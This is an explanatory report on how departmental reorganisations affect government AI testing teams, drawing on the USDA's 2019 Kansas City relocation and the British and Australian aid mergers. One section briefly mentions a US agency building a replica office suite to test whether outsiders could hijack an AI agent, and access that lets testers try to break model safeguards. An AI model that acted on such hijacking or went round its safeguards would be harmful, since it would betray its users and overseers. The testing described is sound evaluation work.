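# What departmental reorganisations do to a state's technical AI evaluation capacity

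## Reorganisations and government AI testing teams: the background

A government reorganisation changes which department holds a function. Officials in Britain and Australia call this a machinery of government change. The public mostly sees new names and ministers, but specialist teams several layers below the minister also move, and a few of those teams now test artificial intelligence. A government AI testing team runs its own technical tests of advanced AI models, looking for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack, and for weak safeguards. Britain has the AI Security Institute. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as it was called in March 2026, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both went through reorganisations in 2025 and 2026. Because part of a team's ability to test never belonged to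 its department, the team can lose some of that ability in a move even if it keeps its name and budget.

### Merger, abolition and transfer

A merger joins two departments or folds a smaller body into a larger one. An abolition closes a department and either hands its functions to others or ends them. A transfer moves a team or function from one department to another and leaves the team intact. One announcement can contain all three. In July 2026 the British government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), DSIT's functions would go to several other departments and the AI Security Institute would go to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. This abolished DSIT and transferred the institute to a new parent department (the one that employs a team's staff, sets their pay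 terms and answers for their budget). The UK Space Agency had merged into DSIT on 1 April 2026 (DSIT, 2026), less than four months before the break-up.

In Britain the prime minister decides on departmental reorganisations almost alone. The Institute for Government, a think tank, explains in *Making and breaking Whitehall departments* (2010), its study of thirty years of changes, that this power comes from the royal prerogative, the old powers of the monarch that ministers now exercise in the Crown's name. Parliament becomes involved afterwards if a change creates a new secretary of state, or retitles one whom existing legislation names, because this needs a transfer of functions order under the Ministers of the Crown Act 1975. According to the Institute's *Machinery of government changes*, such an order generally stands unless MPs object. Smaller shifts of work may not reach the prime minister.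 According to The National Archives' *Machinery of Government and organisational change*, the permanent secretaries, the top officials of the two departments, usually agree these between themselves. An office that rests on an Act of Parliament is harder to move. Tony Blair announced the Department for Constitutional Affairs in 2003, but Parliament did not confirm it until 2005. It was the only change between 1979 and 2009 that needed an Act.

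In the United States, the main power to reorganise departments lies with Congress. Between 1932 and 1984, Congress repeatedly gave presidents temporary authority to submit reorganisation plans, which under most versions of the law took effect unless one or both houses voted them down. Presidents submitted more than a hundred plans, including the one that created the Environmental Protection Agency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not veto executive action without passing a law, Congress rewrote the procedure to require its approval, and the authority lapsed in 1984. Two bills introduced in February 2025 would revive it.

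A president can still reorganise some offices without a new statute. *The President's Reorganization Authority*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, says the president may reorganise or abolish offices that the president established, but may not override an act of Congress. Agency heads also have their own powers to reorganise, which the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Reorganization* sets out. So an American testing team that Congress has never written into law can change its name, size or parent organisation nearly as fast as a British one.

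### How a team moves

The British government has withdrawn the Cabinet Office's manual for departmental reorganisations, *Machinery of Government changes* (2010), and the current guidance is available only by email request. Other official papers still show the sequence of steps fairly well.

A reorganisation starts with an announcement, often with very little warning. Most of the new or split departments that the Institute for Government studied had less than four days to prepare, and one had a single night. A function usually changes hands as soon as a minister has made a statement to Parliament, but practice varies a good deal. Among the changes that DSIT went through in 2025, the broadband agency had nineteen days between announcement and move, and the Space Agency had more than seven months. The government announced the transfer of responsibility for severe space weather on 17 December,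 after it had taken effect on 1 December.

When a function moves to another department, the team's head answers to a different permanent secretary and different ministers, who may know nothing of its work. Under the National Archives' *Parliamentary considerations*, the old department's parliamentary office should brief the new one on past and expected questions from MPs and on any current committee inquiries.

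The legal changes come after a new department opens. DSIT opened on 7 February 2023, but the order that completed its creation, *The Secretaries of State for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2023), came into force twelve weeks later, on 3 May. Ministers' titles can also change before the law does. The Privy Council (2026) recorded Lisa Nandy taking office on 21 July 2026 as Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, followed by the two older offices, including Science, Innovation and Technology, in brackets. The 2023 order moved "all property, rights and liabilities" connected with each function, let the new minister carry on any unfinished business, and made existing contracts and other agreements apply as if they named the new minister.

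Responsibility for spending also takes time to move. Each department has an accounting officer, the official who answers personally to Parliament for its spending. Under the government's template for these changes, the *Accounting Officer Appointment Letter*, the old department's accounting officer stays answerable until Parliament approves a revised budget, and the new department uses the old one's accounting systems in the meantime. For some months, new ministers can therefore set a team's priorities while its old department still accounts for its spending.

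A reorganisation can also affect terms of employment. A civil servant who changes department alone has to complete a transfer form. *How to move roles across the Civil Service* exempts whole business areas that move in a machinery of government change, but their staff still end up with a different employer. Allowances, annual leave, pension contributions and bonuses can all differ, according to *Staff transfers further details for employees*. Aligning them takes money that the Treasury may not provide. Dunton (2025), in a history of such changes for *Civil Service World*, reports a union leader's account of one short-lived department that closed before anyone had finished aligning its staff's pay.

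Specialists have more at stake in a reorganisation than most staff because some teams have pay flexibility, which is permission to pay specialists above the normal civil service scale. If that permission covers the old department rather than the team by name, the new department must already have an equivalent or request one.

IT and buildings usually follow slowly. Officials at the environment department that Blair created in 2001 told the Institute for Government that it took six to nine months to begin sorting out IT, personnel systems and offices. The Institute's *Creating and dismantling government departments* estimates that the direct cost of a new department starts at about £15 million. DSIT got its estates, security and digital services from a unit that also served the energy department, so a team leaving DSIT may have to leave those services behind. An office worker can get by for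 a while on an old laptop, but a team that stores unreleased details of AI models needs systems with the right accreditation. The National Archives warns that a receiving department may lack both the accreditation and the infrastructure.

Staff normally keep their security clearance when they change departments. Under *Step by step for a successful transfer*, the guidance for individual moves, the new department arranges the transfer of clearance through its own vetting authority and starts a fresh check if the post needs a higher level. Under the same guidance, managers must not agree a start date until that is complete. A team whose transfer took effect with a ministerial statement has no start date to postpone, so if the new department requires a higher level of clearance, some people may be in post without access to part of their own work. The new department may also reserve certain posts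 for British nationals, as Dunton notes of one earlier merger, and that would matter in a field that recruits internationally.

### What an AI testing team depends on

In mid-2026, while still part of DSIT, the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, with leaders who had run teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These are specialist staff, hired for scarce technical knowledge, who could readily find work outside government. The department owns their posts and sets their pay, but in a reorganisation they can resign rather than transfer, and their knowledge would leave with them.

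Access to the models is an unusual asset because the government holds it mostly by the companies' consent. According to NIST (2026), CAISI's memoranda of understanding provided privileged access to models before and after release, confidential sharing of results, and a waiver of the companies' terms of service so that testers could try to break the safeguards. Separate research agreements gave CAISI private benchmarks and proprietary data from outside organisations. Such agreements formally belong to the institution that signed them, and a British-style transfer order would carry them across to its successor. But voluntary access depends on the companies' continued willingness, which rests partly on a few people on each side who know each other and trust each other with secrets. If the people on the government side leave, early access may become slower or more limited even though the memorandum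 remains in place.

The AI Security Institute had priority access to a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, but that access depended on whoever controlled the machines. When one department oversees both the computers and the testers, a single minister can settle disputes over who uses the computers first, but if a reorganisation separates them, the departments have to negotiate priority.

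Test suites are the sets of tasks, grading code and simulated environments that a team uses to measure a model. They are the easiest part of its capacity to move. Inspect, the British institute's testing software, is open source, so nobody can lose it in a reorganisation. Work that British officials write is Crown copyright whichever department employs them. CAISI built a replica of Google's office software from scratch, with thousands of invented user files, to test whether outsiders could hijack an AI agent working inside it. All of this can be copied in about an afternoon. The skill of building new suites is harder to move and matters more. Models improve quickly enough to make last year's tests too easy, so a suite loses value every month without the people who built it.

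A security clearance belongs to an individual, but it lasts only while that person is in a post that requires it and has an employer that maintains it. Testing whether AI models can help with biological or cyber weapons also draws on people whom the team doesn't employ. CAISI chaired a taskforce with members from the energy, defence and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Those experts stay with their own agencies. CAISI can lead the taskforce only while the other members accept it as chair, and a move could strengthen or weaken that position, depending on where the team ends up.

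The parent department, and ultimately its ministers, decide what a testing team can publish. The team's reports may embarrass a company that the government is courting, or reveal more about a weakness than a security official would like. Over years, a team and its ministers can develop an unwritten understanding about what the team can publish and how quickly, but new ministers have no obligation to honour it. Political backing may not carry over either. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, a connection that depended on one official and one prime minister.

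### Retention, institutional memory and output

Three outcomes show whether a team came through a move intact, and retention is the simplest to count. It is usually measured by attrition, the share of staff who leave in a given period, normally a year. Some staff would leave anyway, so a more useful figure is excess leavers, the number of departures above what would be expected without a reorganisation. For example, a hypothetical laboratory with forty scientists and a normal annual attrition of 10 per cent would normally lose four a year. If fourteen leave in the year after a move, ten of them are excess leavers.

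Headcount alone can hide the damage a reorganisation does, because a team that loses ten senior scientists and hires ten graduates stays the same size. Figures by grade help to show the loss. The number of leavers also depends on whether it includes people who stay behind in the old department, since they have left the team but not the government.

Institutional memory is what an organisation can still use of its past work, held in people, records and working routines. Nobody has a good direct measure of it. The Institute for Government left the loss of institutional memory out of the 2010 cost estimates, and therefore called them conservative. Measurement is difficult partly because unwritten knowledge can't be inventoried. The National Archives' *Planning for machinery of government change* includes knowledge "held informally in personal folders or not written down" in its list of things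 to hand over. One workable proxy is the share of staff who were there before the move. For a testing team, a better one might be whether current staff can rerun an old evaluation and get the old result, or explain why an earlier test went wrong.

A unit's output is the work that can be counted, such as reports published, grants processed and models tested. A report that appears two months after a move probably reflects work done well before it, so steady publication in the first six months is weak evidence of the move's effect. In AI testing, the count also misses a lot because it excludes results shared confidentially with companies, and the number of models tested depends on how many models companies release.

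A fall in any of these after a reorganisation doesn't show that the reorganisation caused it, because a confounder, something else that changed at the same time, could also explain the fall. Suppose that the finance ministry cut the invented laboratory's budget by a quarter in the month it moved. The ten excess leavers might have gone because of the move, the cut, or both. Now suppose that a second laboratory of the same size and normal attrition had the same cut but did not move, and lost six more scientists than usual. The move would then account for roughly four of the first laboratory's ten excess leavers, provided the two laboratories were otherwise alike and the move and the cut did not worsen each other's effects.

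In real reorganisations there is seldom a comparable laboratory that stayed put, and confounders are almost unavoidable. Many British reorganisations happen early in a prime minister's tenure, as the Institute for Government points out, so new priorities, new ministers and often a new budget arrive with the new department. Hiring by AI companies can also confuse the picture. If they raise salaries in the year a government moves its testing team, some researchers will leave who would have left without the move.

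## Two US agricultural research agencies moved to Kansas City, 2019

In 2019 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) moved most of the posts at two of its research agencies from Washington to Kansas City, Missouri, about a thousand miles away. The Economic Research Service (ERS) employs mostly economists, who study subjects such as farm trade, food safety and the rural economy. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) employs scientists and grant managers, who award about $2 billion a year to universities and other institutions. Both agencies stayed inside the department and their staff kept the same work, but most of them had to choose between moving and leaving. The case is therefore evidence of how that choice affects specialist staff, but not of how a new parent department would affect them.

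In August 2018 the department notified Congress that it intended to make ERS report to its chief economist and to look for a site outside the Washington region for most employees of both agencies. Officials later dropped the change to ERS's reporting line but went ahead with the relocation.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied the move twice. *Evidence-Based Policy Making* (2022) assessed the analysis behind the decision. *Agency Relocations* (2022) traced staffing and output from fiscal 2015 to fiscal 2021, using personnel records, ERS's publications and NIFA's grant systems. Fiscal 2019 ended on 30 September 2019, the day the move took effect. The second study had no comparison agency, so the evidence that the move caused the changes is mainly their timing.

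### The department's case and the costs it left out

The department gave three reasons for leaving Washington. Officials said that both agencies had high turnover among scientists and economists and struggled to recruit in such an expensive city. Moving would also put staff closer to farmers and to the land-grant universities, which train many agricultural researchers. Finally, the department estimated that the move would save nearly $300 million in rent and staffing over 15 years, or $194 million in present value. Federal salaries vary by location, so the staffing part of that saving meant lower pay for the same job. The American Statistical Association objected that the department had not named any problem with having ERS in Washington.

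The savings estimate assumed that nobody would leave because of the move. GAO pointed out that it therefore omitted the loss of experienced staff's knowledge, the cost of hiring and training replacements, the lower productivity of newcomers and the disruption while posts stood empty. The department also didn't discuss how late research and grants would affect the people waiting for them, or what moving would cost employees and their families. Staff had warned about much of this. In briefing papers before the move, ERS employees predicted that 65 to 75 per cent of staff would leave if the agency went beyond commuting distance. NIFA employees predicted that productivity could suffer for two years.

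Officials replied that they had expected some attrition but assumed it would be about the same in all four shortlisted places, so counting it would not have helped them choose. GAO answered that counting it could have changed the size of every estimate. It added that the department had never surveyed staff to test this assumption, and NIFA employees had said that retention would depend on the location. On rent and staffing alone, the best of the other three places would have saved $193 million, about $1 million less than Kansas City, so even a small difference in attrition could have changed the ranking. Kansas City also had an incentive package potentially worth another $26 million, though most of it went to the building's owners.

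The shortlist had a similar weakness. Ernst & Young, the department's consultants, ranked 40 metropolitan areas on cost, workforce, infrastructure and quality of life, with cost making up almost 42 per cent of the score. The department dropped the 14 lowest-ranked areas, then those with the highest cost of living, then those without an existing building large enough for both agencies. The last two steps removed the five highest-ranked areas and greater Washington, where existing staff could have commuted to some sites.

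The department neither accepted nor rejected these findings, but it objected to the standards behind them. Some of the guidance GAO applied came out after the decision, and the department did not think an executive agency had to meet a standard written by an arm of Congress. GAO agreed that the later guidance had not bound the department, but replied that its standard drew on expert advice and on government guidance from several countries, and that a department can follow good practice even when the law doesn't require an analysis. The objection about timing is fair, but it doesn't excuse omitting attrition costs, because the department knew about the risk of attrition before it chose Kansas City.

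### Who left

The secretary of agriculture chose the Kansas City region in June 2019. The department said it would move 253 of the 329 posts at the Economic Research Service and 294 of the 315 at the National Institute of Food and Agriculture, including some vacant ones. The agency heads and senior managers stayed in Washington. Employees whose posts were moving had until 30 September, less than four months, to decide whether to go. According to the Government Accountability Office, the department's leaders had told managers not to collect employees' views while planning the move. Union officials had suggested Raleigh, North Carolina, which was close enough to Washington for some employees to keep their jobs with a long or weekly commute.

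The table shows permanent full-time staff at the end of each fiscal year, from GAO's figures.

| Fiscal year | ERS staff | ERS staff with over 2 years' service | NIFA staff | NIFA staff with over 2 years' service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 317 | 250 | 321 | 275 |
| 2016 | 308 | 233 | 314 | 252 |
| 2017 | 297 | 231 | 307 | 235 |
| 2018 | 273 | 229 | 288 | 236 |
| 2019 | 210 | 177 | 197 | 165 |
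| 2020 | 193 | 88 | 183 | 56 |
| 2021 | 246 | 83 | 246 | 51 |

The lowest point came between two of these rows. In July 2020 each agency had about 150 people.

An estimated 121 people left ERS in fiscal 2019 and 157 left NIFA, compared with 34 and 29 the year before. At the 2018 departure rates of about 11 per cent at ERS and 9 per cent at NIFA, the agencies would have lost roughly 31 and 27 people. About 90 more people therefore left ERS than expected, and 130 more left NIFA, for a total of 220 out of a combined staff of 561. This estimate is rough because it uses only one normal year as its baseline, the last weeks of that year came after the first announcement, and some of those who left only transferred to other parts of the department.

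The table's 2019 figure of 210 ERS staff is probably too high as well. ERS began that year with 273 people, hired 18 and lost about 121, which should have left 170. GAO found that the department had been slow to record internal transfers. On the day of the move, the department's records still placed 194 ERS staff in Washington, although the plan left only 76 posts there.

Both agencies had been shrinking since 2015, so the move doesn't explain every departure. But departures surged between the announcement and the deadline, before the pandemic, and staff had predicted heavy losses. The agency that kept more of its posts in Washington also lost a smaller share of its staff. ERS kept 23 per cent of its posts there and lost 44 per cent of its staff that year, while NIFA kept 7 per cent and lost 55 per cent. Comparing only two agencies is weak evidence, but it is hard to think of another cause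 that would produce this pattern. Losses on this scale are a severe scenario for an AI testing team that changes department but keeps its offices.

AFGE Local 3403 (2026), the union that represents the researchers, reports that 85 per cent of affected staff resigned or retired in 2019. GAO's "over half" is a share of all staff, including those whose posts stayed in Washington. By either measure, the employees' forecast was much more accurate than the department's assumption that nobody would leave.

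The missing costs may still have been smaller than the saving. Each of the 220 excess departures would have had to cost about $880,000 to cancel out the $194 million, and recruitment and training would cost far less than that. Whether the move saved money therefore depends on the value of the lost expertise and the delayed work, which nobody has priced. GAO called the savings estimate unreliable but did not conclude that the move had lost money.

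### What happened to the work

ERS published fewer research reports and journal articles in fiscal 2019 and 2020, and its officials blamed the loss of staff. The decline began before the move took effect, while people were leaving. The number of outlook reports, which give short-term forecasts for farm markets, held steady. The law requires these reports, which take about four weeks each, so managers gave them priority over research reports and journal articles, which can take up to two years.

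Data on ERS's output are incomplete. GAO considered counts of journal articles before fiscal 2018 too unreliable to use, so the baseline for articles is a single year. In *USDA Research Integrity and Capacity* (2020), the department's inspector general found no case in fiscal 2017 to 2019 where a change of policy or process had affected publication, but could not fully assess the effects because it could not establish how many publications there had been.

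At NIFA the clearest damage was to capacity grants, the formula funding that supports agricultural research at land-grant universities and similar institutions. The agency lost seven of its eight budget staff in fiscal 2019. The budget team made up less than 3 per cent of NIFA's staff, but its loss held up payments to every recipient. The agency hired four replacements between September and December and three more in February and March, and borrowed five people intermittently from another USDA agency. By 31 March 2020 none of that year's 454 capacity grants had received a payment, whereas in the three previous years between 33 and 99 per cent had received one by that date. By the end of May 2020, 98 per cent had been paid, so the delay lasted about two months. The pandemic explains little of the delay, since the department moved to maximum telework only in March.

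The evidence is weaker for competitive grants, which outside scientists review. The median time from receiving a proposal to funding it rose from 205 days for those submitted in fiscal 2018 to 235 days for those submitted in 2019. By the end of the following March, NIFA had funded only 53 per cent of the 2019 grants, the lowest share in six years, but the share had already fallen from 94 per cent for 2015 grants to 65 per cent for 2018 grants. NIFA officials said that changes in regulations and late budgets, among other things, also affected speed. The move probably lengthened a delay that was already growing.

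### How much had recovered by 2021

GAO concluded that staffing and productivity had "largely recovered" by the end of fiscal 2021, two years after the move. ERS was issuing about as many research reports as in the few years before the move. NIFA was paying capacity grants on time again, and had processed competitive proposals submitted in fiscal 2020 faster than those from any of the previous five years.

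In September 2021 ERS still had 10 per cent fewer staff than in 2018 and NIFA had 15 per cent fewer, and 2018 was already a low year. Only by June 2022 had both passed their 2018 levels, with 285 staff at ERS and 323 at NIFA. GAO also wrote that the agencies had regained or exceeded their 2018 numbers in key positions by the end of fiscal 2021. ERS did have more economists (168, up from 165), but the report's appendix shows that NIFA had fewer managers and supervisors (27, down from 38). Officials had said in 2020 that the shortage of managers was slowing recruitment, because too few people were left to make hiring decisions.

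Staff experience had not recovered. Before the move, more than 80 per cent of staff at each agency had over two years' service. By September 2021, 66 per cent of ERS staff and 79 per cent of NIFA staff had two years or less. Anyone with longer service had joined before the move took effect, so the last row of the table also shows how many staff remained from before the move, 83 at ERS and 51 at NIFA. If people had kept leaving at the 2018 rate, about 190 of ERS's 273 staff and 214 of NIFA's 288 would still have been there.

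Headcount and output recovered well before experience did, but the recovery in output doesn't settle whether the lost experience mattered. It may have mattered less for grant processing, because newcomers can learn written procedures fairly quickly. But NIFA had also increased its grants management specialists from 17 to 29, so its faster processing may reflect more staff as much as equally capable staff. At ERS, some of the reports and articles published in 2021 could have been started before the move, given how long they take. A count of reports also doesn't measure their quality, or whether anyone in the office could still explain an old forecasting model.

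The agencies had few written plans to help newcomers. In May 2017 the department had asked its agencies not to write detailed workforce plans, and officials did not explain why to GAO. Neither agency had a formal succession plan for its critical posts before or after the move, so much of what departing managers knew about filling those posts was probably lost when they left.

On an index of employee engagement and satisfaction based on a federal survey, ERS fell from 67 in 2018 to 37 in 2019 and then rose to 79 in 2021, while NIFA went from 45 to 20 to 70. Most of the 2018 workforce had left by 2021, and most of the people who answered that year had joined after the move, so the rise is weak evidence of how the 2018 staff felt.

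The make-up of the staff changed too. Between 2018 and 2021 the share of Black employees fell from 22 to 9 per cent at ERS and from 47 to 19 per cent at NIFA. The share aged 40 or over fell from 75 to 58 per cent at ERS and from 81 to 67 per cent at NIFA. The share of women fell from 47 to 39 per cent at ERS and barely changed at NIFA. The age and sex figures come from the headcounts in the appendix to GAO's report, because its main text swaps the two agencies' figures.

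The later recovery came partly from relaxing the requirement to work in Kansas City. From November 2021 the department let agencies recruit for some posts without specifying a location. NIFA hired 71 people into permanently remote jobs between August 2021 and May 2022, and its officials said these posts seemed to attract more candidates. By fiscal 2022 ERS was productive by its own count. *ERS Annual Report FY 2022* lists 161 reports and 112 journal articles, though the reports include outlook newsletters and magazine features as well as research reports.

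### The second order to move

In July 2025 the department announced a much larger reorganisation around five regional hubs. It expected to keep no more than 2,000 of its 4,600 employees in the Washington region. On 23 April 2026 it extended the plan to ERS and NIFA. According to USDA (2026), some of the posts still in Washington would move to Kansas City, as would posts that had moved there in 2019 and had "since sprawled across the country". The order therefore also covered remote staff. The department gave much the same reasons as in 2019. It wanted researchers closer to farmers and to the universities that train them, and it expected the agencies to run more efficiently.

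AFGE Local 3403 said that 76 per cent of the affected employees did not intend to move. The department had again not studied how many people would leave because of the moves, though it planned about 16,000 hires across its agencies, mostly to offset expected attrition (Heckman and Newhouse, *USDA hasn't looked at staff attrition ahead of relocations*, 2026). It had already lost roughly 20,000 employees in 2025 through resignation offers and dismissals, according to DTN's *USDA Details Agency Moves Out of DC* (2026). Any later fall in output will therefore be harder to trace to relocation than it was in 2019. All eight recommendations that GAO made after the first move were still open in March 2025, including one that the department apply its own reorganisation rules to decisions by the secretary.

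Employees' stated intentions can overstate or understate how many will move. Some employees told Government Executive (2026) that they had accepted relocation only because they could not otherwise ask for a medical or hardship exemption. Others had accepted while applying for jobs elsewhere. A count of acceptances would therefore overstate the number who will move.

Congress had more influence this time because it had put a provision in the fiscal 2026 spending law that barred the department from reorganising without the approval of the House and Senate appropriations committees. A federal judge in San Francisco called that provision "significant" (Heckman 2026, *Judge extends temporary pause in USDA relocations as he considers indefinite freeze*). In October he blocked the department from moving about 2,600 employees while the case continues (Heckman 2026, *A judge just put USDA's employee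 relocation plans on ice*), and in early November he refused to lift the order (Heckman 2026, *USDA's request to lift stay on employee relocations denied by federal judge*). The agencies may still lose staff. In 2019 most departures came before the deadline, and employees who received notices in April 2026 had nearly six months to find other work before the October ruling.

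## Aid departments absorbed by foreign ministries in Britain and Australia

On 16 June 2020 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, announced that the Department for International Development (DFID) would merge with the Foreign & Commonwealth Office to form the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (FCDO), which opened eleven weeks later. DFID had spent £10.8 billion in 2019-20, four times as much as the Foreign Office, but it supplied only a fifth of the new department's 17,000 staff. Most DFID staff could stay where they lived, unlike the researchers whose posts went to Kansas City, but the FCDO mixed them into joint teams with diplomats. The merger is therefore good evidence of what happens to specialist staff inside a larger generalist department, but weaker evidence about a transfer that keeps a team together.

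Margaret Thatcher's government put the aid ministry under the Foreign Office in 1979, and Tony Blair's took it out again in 1997. Boris Johnson put aid back under the Foreign Office because he wanted aid and diplomacy to serve the same ends, with the foreign secretary deciding how to spend the aid.

In *Progress with the merger of the Foreign & Commonwealth Office* (2024), the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits departments for Parliament, assessed how well officials had carried out the merger, but not whether merging was a good idea. It found too little evidence to judge value for money because the objectives were unclear and the department had not tracked all the costs or the benefits.

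The FCDO counted £24.7 million in merger costs over three financial years, mostly for IT, consultants and temporary staff, and the pay of the team running the merger. Its annual accounts had reported merger costs of £27.6 million for 2021-22 alone, but it later reduced that year's figure to £12.8 million by taking out two large IT programmes. It argued that the old departments would have needed a new personnel and finance system anyway, and work on one had begun in 2018. But the business case for that system showed an £8 million increase because of the merger, while the department later put the merger's share at £1.5 million. The true total is higher than £24.7 million, because that figure includes neither sum and leaves out the working time that staff lost, which the department thought too complex to measure.

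### Advisers, vacancies and attrition

Between 2019 and 2022 the number of roles for expert development advisers, who specialise in fields such as health, climate and economics, fell 14 per cent, from 867 to 747. In January 2024 a quarter of the programme management posts in the department's portfolio of major aid programmes were vacant, and the department rated the risk of losing its development skills as "severe". Both figures count posts, so they do not show how many of DFID's specialists resigned. The NAO gives no earlier vacancy rate, so it is unclear how much of the shortage was new.

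The table shows attrition, which here includes people who moved to other departments.

| Financial year | Foreign Office (%) | DFID (%) | FCDO (%) | Civil service average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018-19 | 5.1 | 7.8 | – | 9.7 |
| 2019-20 | 7.3 | 11.0 | – | 10.3 |
| 2020-21 | – | – | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| 2021-22 | – | – | 10.8 | 13.6 |
| 2022-23 | – | – | 10.0 | 11.9 |

The FCDO lost staff faster than the Foreign Office had, but never as fast as DFID in its last full year. Weighting the two departments' 2019-20 rates by headcount gives a joint attrition rate of about 8 per cent. By 2022-23 the rate had risen by about two percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for the civil service average. The weighting is rough, because the headcounts include locally hired embassy staff and the attrition rates may not. Even so, these figures show no mass departure like the one from the American research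 agencies.

The increase was larger among senior people. Attrition at Grade 6, the grade just below the senior civil service, rose from 5.3 per cent in 2019-20 to 10.4 per cent in 2022-23, so the reported near-doubling is correct. Among senior civil servants it rose from 7.6 to 11.7 per cent. The NAO does not say whether the 5.3 per cent covers both former departments. If it covers only the Foreign Office, part of the increase comes from adding DFID's staff, who had been leaving at a higher rate before the merger. The figures by grade also do not separate development specialists from diplomats, so they show that the FCDO was losing experienced people more quickly but not which kind of experience it was losing.

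### Why expertise had to wait

By April 2021, seven months after the FCDO opened, 97 per cent of its staff worked in merged teams. Pay and IT took much longer to combine. UK-based staff got a single pay structure in September 2022, and the last overseas post followed in January 2023. Former DFID staff joined the common personnel and finance system only in October 2022, so for two years people on the same team used different systems. Overseas allowances still differed in March 2024, and two people doing similar jobs could receive very different packages.

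Money caused some of the delay. In 2021 the department planned to cut its workforce costs by 20 per cent and use part of the savings to align pay. When the government abandoned the headcount cuts, officials had to rework the pay proposals to fit the existing budget.

The plan was also too big. Senior officials saw the merger as a chance to fix old problems in both departments, and they ended up with 59 pieces of work to finish in about two years. In November 2021 they sorted these into four groups. The 13 "must do" items included common IT, devices, personnel policies and terms of employment. They put work to strengthen development expertise in the last group, "rescope/remove", along with ten other items.

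That label covered both work that had gone far enough to leave the portfolio and work that needed redesigning, and the NAO does not say which applied to development expertise. Later events are better evidence that the department gave expertise lower priority. In February 2022 the government's project reviewers gave the whole portfolio a red rating, meaning that success looked unachievable. The department cut it to seven programmes, on subjects such as IT, finance and pay, and finished them all by April 2023. None dealt with development expertise. The department recruited and accredited some new advisers in the meantime, but it did not agree a framework for managing its skills until September 2023, three years after the merger.

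There was a practical reason for putting it off. A broader item in the same group, on expertise across the whole workforce, depended on a long-term staffing plan, and successive foreign secretaries wanted different kinds of department, such as a smaller one with fully integrated teams or a larger one organised by both region and theme. Officials could buy laptops before a minister had settled that question, but they could hardly plan how many health advisers to employ.

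The merger also had seven transformation directors between September 2020 and the summer of 2023. Three were temporary cover, and completed tenures ranged from two to 15 months, though more senior officials provided some continuity. The directors' team was responsible for preserving expertise through the merger, and the NAO warned that such turnover slows progress and risks losing corporate knowledge.

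Some of the practical changes mainly affected DFID's staff. The merged department closed DFID's London headquarters and required its former staff to obtain Developed Vetting, the highest level of security clearance. DFID had required a lower level. Because of the new rule, the personnel department could not use agency workers to cover its own shortages. Slow recruitment also left teams understaffed, and staff without British nationality could not apply for certain jobs.

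### What the aid cuts could explain

The British government cut aid while it was merging the departments. In July 2020 it began cutting £2.94 billion from that year's aid spending, and from 2021 it lowered its aid target from 0.7 to 0.5 per cent of national income. The pandemic kept newly merged teams from meeting, and the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the war in Ukraine later diverted staff from the merger. The National Audit Office concluded that it could not separate the merger's effect on staff engagement and attrition from the effects of other factors.

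The cuts alone could account for the fall in adviser roles. Total spending fell by 23 per cent between 2019-20 and 2022-23, mostly in development programmes, while adviser roles fell by 14 per cent over roughly the same years. The FCDO therefore had more adviser roles per pound spent than its predecessors. The need for advice doesn't shrink in proportion to the budget, since closing a health programme responsibly also takes expertise. But an independent DFID would probably have lost some of those posts too.

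The loss of senior development posts overseas is easier to attribute to the merger, because a smaller budget would not by itself have required it. The FCDO rearranged its leadership to combine development with diplomacy, and some embassies lost their dedicated senior development role as a result. According to the NAO, this reduced capacity and weakened the department's credibility and its accountability for aid.

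At first the FCDO had no senior official dedicated to development in London either, because Dominic Raab, the first foreign secretary to run it, wanted full integration. Over the next three years, the government rebuilt much of the senior structure that the merger had removed. It created a director general for humanitarian and development work in March 2022, brought a development minister back into the cabinet that September, and in July 2023 appointed a second permanent secretary responsible for aid spending.

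### What got better

The NAO also found gains. When Ebola broke out in Uganda in 2022, health, political and economic staff responded jointly, combining a small amount of aid with lobbying of other donors. In Indonesia, two teams that had worked separately on low-carbon development became one. Health staff could also call on the department's diplomats, who encouraged their host governments to join COVAX, the international scheme for sharing Covid vaccines. Staff engagement fell from 67 per cent in 2020 to 61 per cent in 2022, but recovered to 66 per cent in 2023, two points above the civil service median.

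The examples come mostly from interviews with the staff involved, in six case studies. They are plausible, but they don't show how the old departments would have managed. DFID and the Foreign Office had been under instruction since 2010 to work more closely overseas. Some staff working on Yemen thought the merger had made no difference because the two teams already cooperated so well.

DFID's methods survived the merger better than its posts did. The FCDO kept DFID's approach to managing programmes and simplified it. In a response published in the International Development Committee's *Assessing Value, Ensuring Impact* (2026), the government called the department a "world leader" in getting value for money from aid and said it had built on DFID's legacy. That can be true even if the department has fewer experts, because written rules can survive a merger that scatters the people who wrote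 them. But the department still needs staff who know when the rules don't fit.

### The Australian merger of 2013

Australia had merged its own aid agency into its foreign ministry seven years earlier. On 18 September 2013 a newly elected government announced that the Australian Agency for International Development (AusAID) would become part of the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT), and AusAID closed six weeks later. Here too the foreign ministry's budget suddenly grew about fourfold. The defence analyst Hugh White observed that DFAT could have kept AusAID as a separate division, but chose to "take AusAID apart and sprinkle its component parts" through the department.

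*Strategic Choice* (Richard Moore, 2019) is the main account of what followed. Moore was a deputy head of AusAID until 2011 and carried out the review independently because nobody else was planning one. He interviewed more than 75 people, most of them senior, including 29 serving DFAT officials. He had wanted more, but the department said the time wasn't right. His interviewees, including the former AusAID staff, were divided, although his background might suggest a bias towards the old agency. More than a third saw more gains than losses, about a quarter were strongly negative, and the rest thought that the basic systems worked but that risks were growing.

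Much of the early loss of expertise was deliberate. According to Moore, DFAT abolished the post of head of aid at its embassies and cut back on senior local staff, internationally recruited experts and the principal specialists in Canberra. His interviewees thought that losing the senior local staff had most harmed the management of aid projects. DFAT relied on capable generalists who could master a subject quickly, and expected them to run long, complicated aid programmes. Ambassadors took over aid decisions, though few had experience of aid. One senior official recalled that AusAID's staff had tried to explain what the programme needed, "but we just couldn't see it".

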